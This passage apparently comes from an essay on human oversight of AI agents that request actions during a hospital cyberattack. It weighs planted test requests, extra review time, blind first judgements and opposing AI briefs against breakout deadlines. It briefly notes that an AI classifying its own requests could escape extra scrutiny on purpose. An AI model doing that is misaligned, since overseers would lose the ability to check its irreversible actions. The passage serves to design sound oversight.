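Planted requests can measure the catch rate, as in Anthropic's study, and may also keep overseers more alert if they know that any request could be a test. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes that an organisation's claim about how an AI agent is supervised should fail if approval logs show "reflexive acceptance". Results from planted cases with convincing briefs would be better evidence than approval logs, because a run of approvals may only mean that the requests were good.

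If the hospital planted one case for every hundred real requests, the pool of ten overseers would handle less than one planted case an hour. Each takes an overseer about 90 seconds, but because the pool is busy only 20 per cent of the time, real requests would wait hardly any longer. The hospital should stop planting cases during a suspected attack. It could also use them to check whether the other safeguards are working, which matters because the physicians who worked with a failing AI rarely noticed the change.

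A button that gives overseers more time helps when a deadline is pushing them towards the AI's answer. Rastogi and others, cited by Swaroop and colleagues, found that people with more time were less anchored to an AI's suggestion and relied more on their own knowledge. If overseers press the button for one request in ten and take three extra minutes each time, the average delay rises by 18 seconds, but the other requests are unaffected.

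The intruder keeps working during those minutes, so the button should do more than pause the countdown. In the hospital's case, it could disable the suspicious account while the overseer checks the calendar, and staff could easily reverse this. Managers would have to authorise it in advance.

### The hospital's request at 130 seconds

Suppose the hospital adds a first judgement and an opposing brief to the request to disconnect the three servers. The overseer first sees the evidence and a list of actions, with no recommendation, and takes 15 seconds to choose "disconnect only C". The AI's recommendation to disconnect all three then appears beside a second AI's case for sparing A and B. Reading and weighing that case takes another 20 seconds. The two steps raise the total from 95 seconds to 130.

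The additional 35 seconds hardly matter against an average intruder. If detection takes five minutes, nearly 22 minutes remain before the average breakout of 2025. At 80 requests an hour, longer reviews raise the pool's utilisation from 20 to 28 per cent, and requests still almost never queue. A second approver would add about the same delay but bring staff time to 180 seconds per request instead of 125.

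Using both safeguards for every request would be a mistake, however. Twelve approvals in a row would take 26 minutes instead of 19, which is too long once detection has used five of the 29 minutes before breakout. If only two of the twelve steps needed the safeguards, the approvals would take about 20 minutes. An overseer who handles 64 requests in a shift would also spend 37 minutes on the extra steps, mostly for routine requests, and may start entering any first judgement just to reach the next screen.

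The hospital could therefore reserve the two safeguards for actions that staff can't fully undo. Disabling an account would go through the ordinary gate, but disconnecting the pharmacy's server would get the longer review because staff can't undo a delay to a patient's treatment. Software outside the AI should decide which actions count as irreversible, since an AI that classified its own requests could avoid the extra scrutiny by mistake or on purpose. If one request in ten qualified, the average approval would take only 3.5 seconds longer.

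Waiting can do irreversible harm too. An intruder who reaches the server that manages every login may copy all the passwords, and reconnecting machines won't undo that. The hospital can limit this risk by splitting the request, sending C through the ordinary gate while A and B get the longer review.
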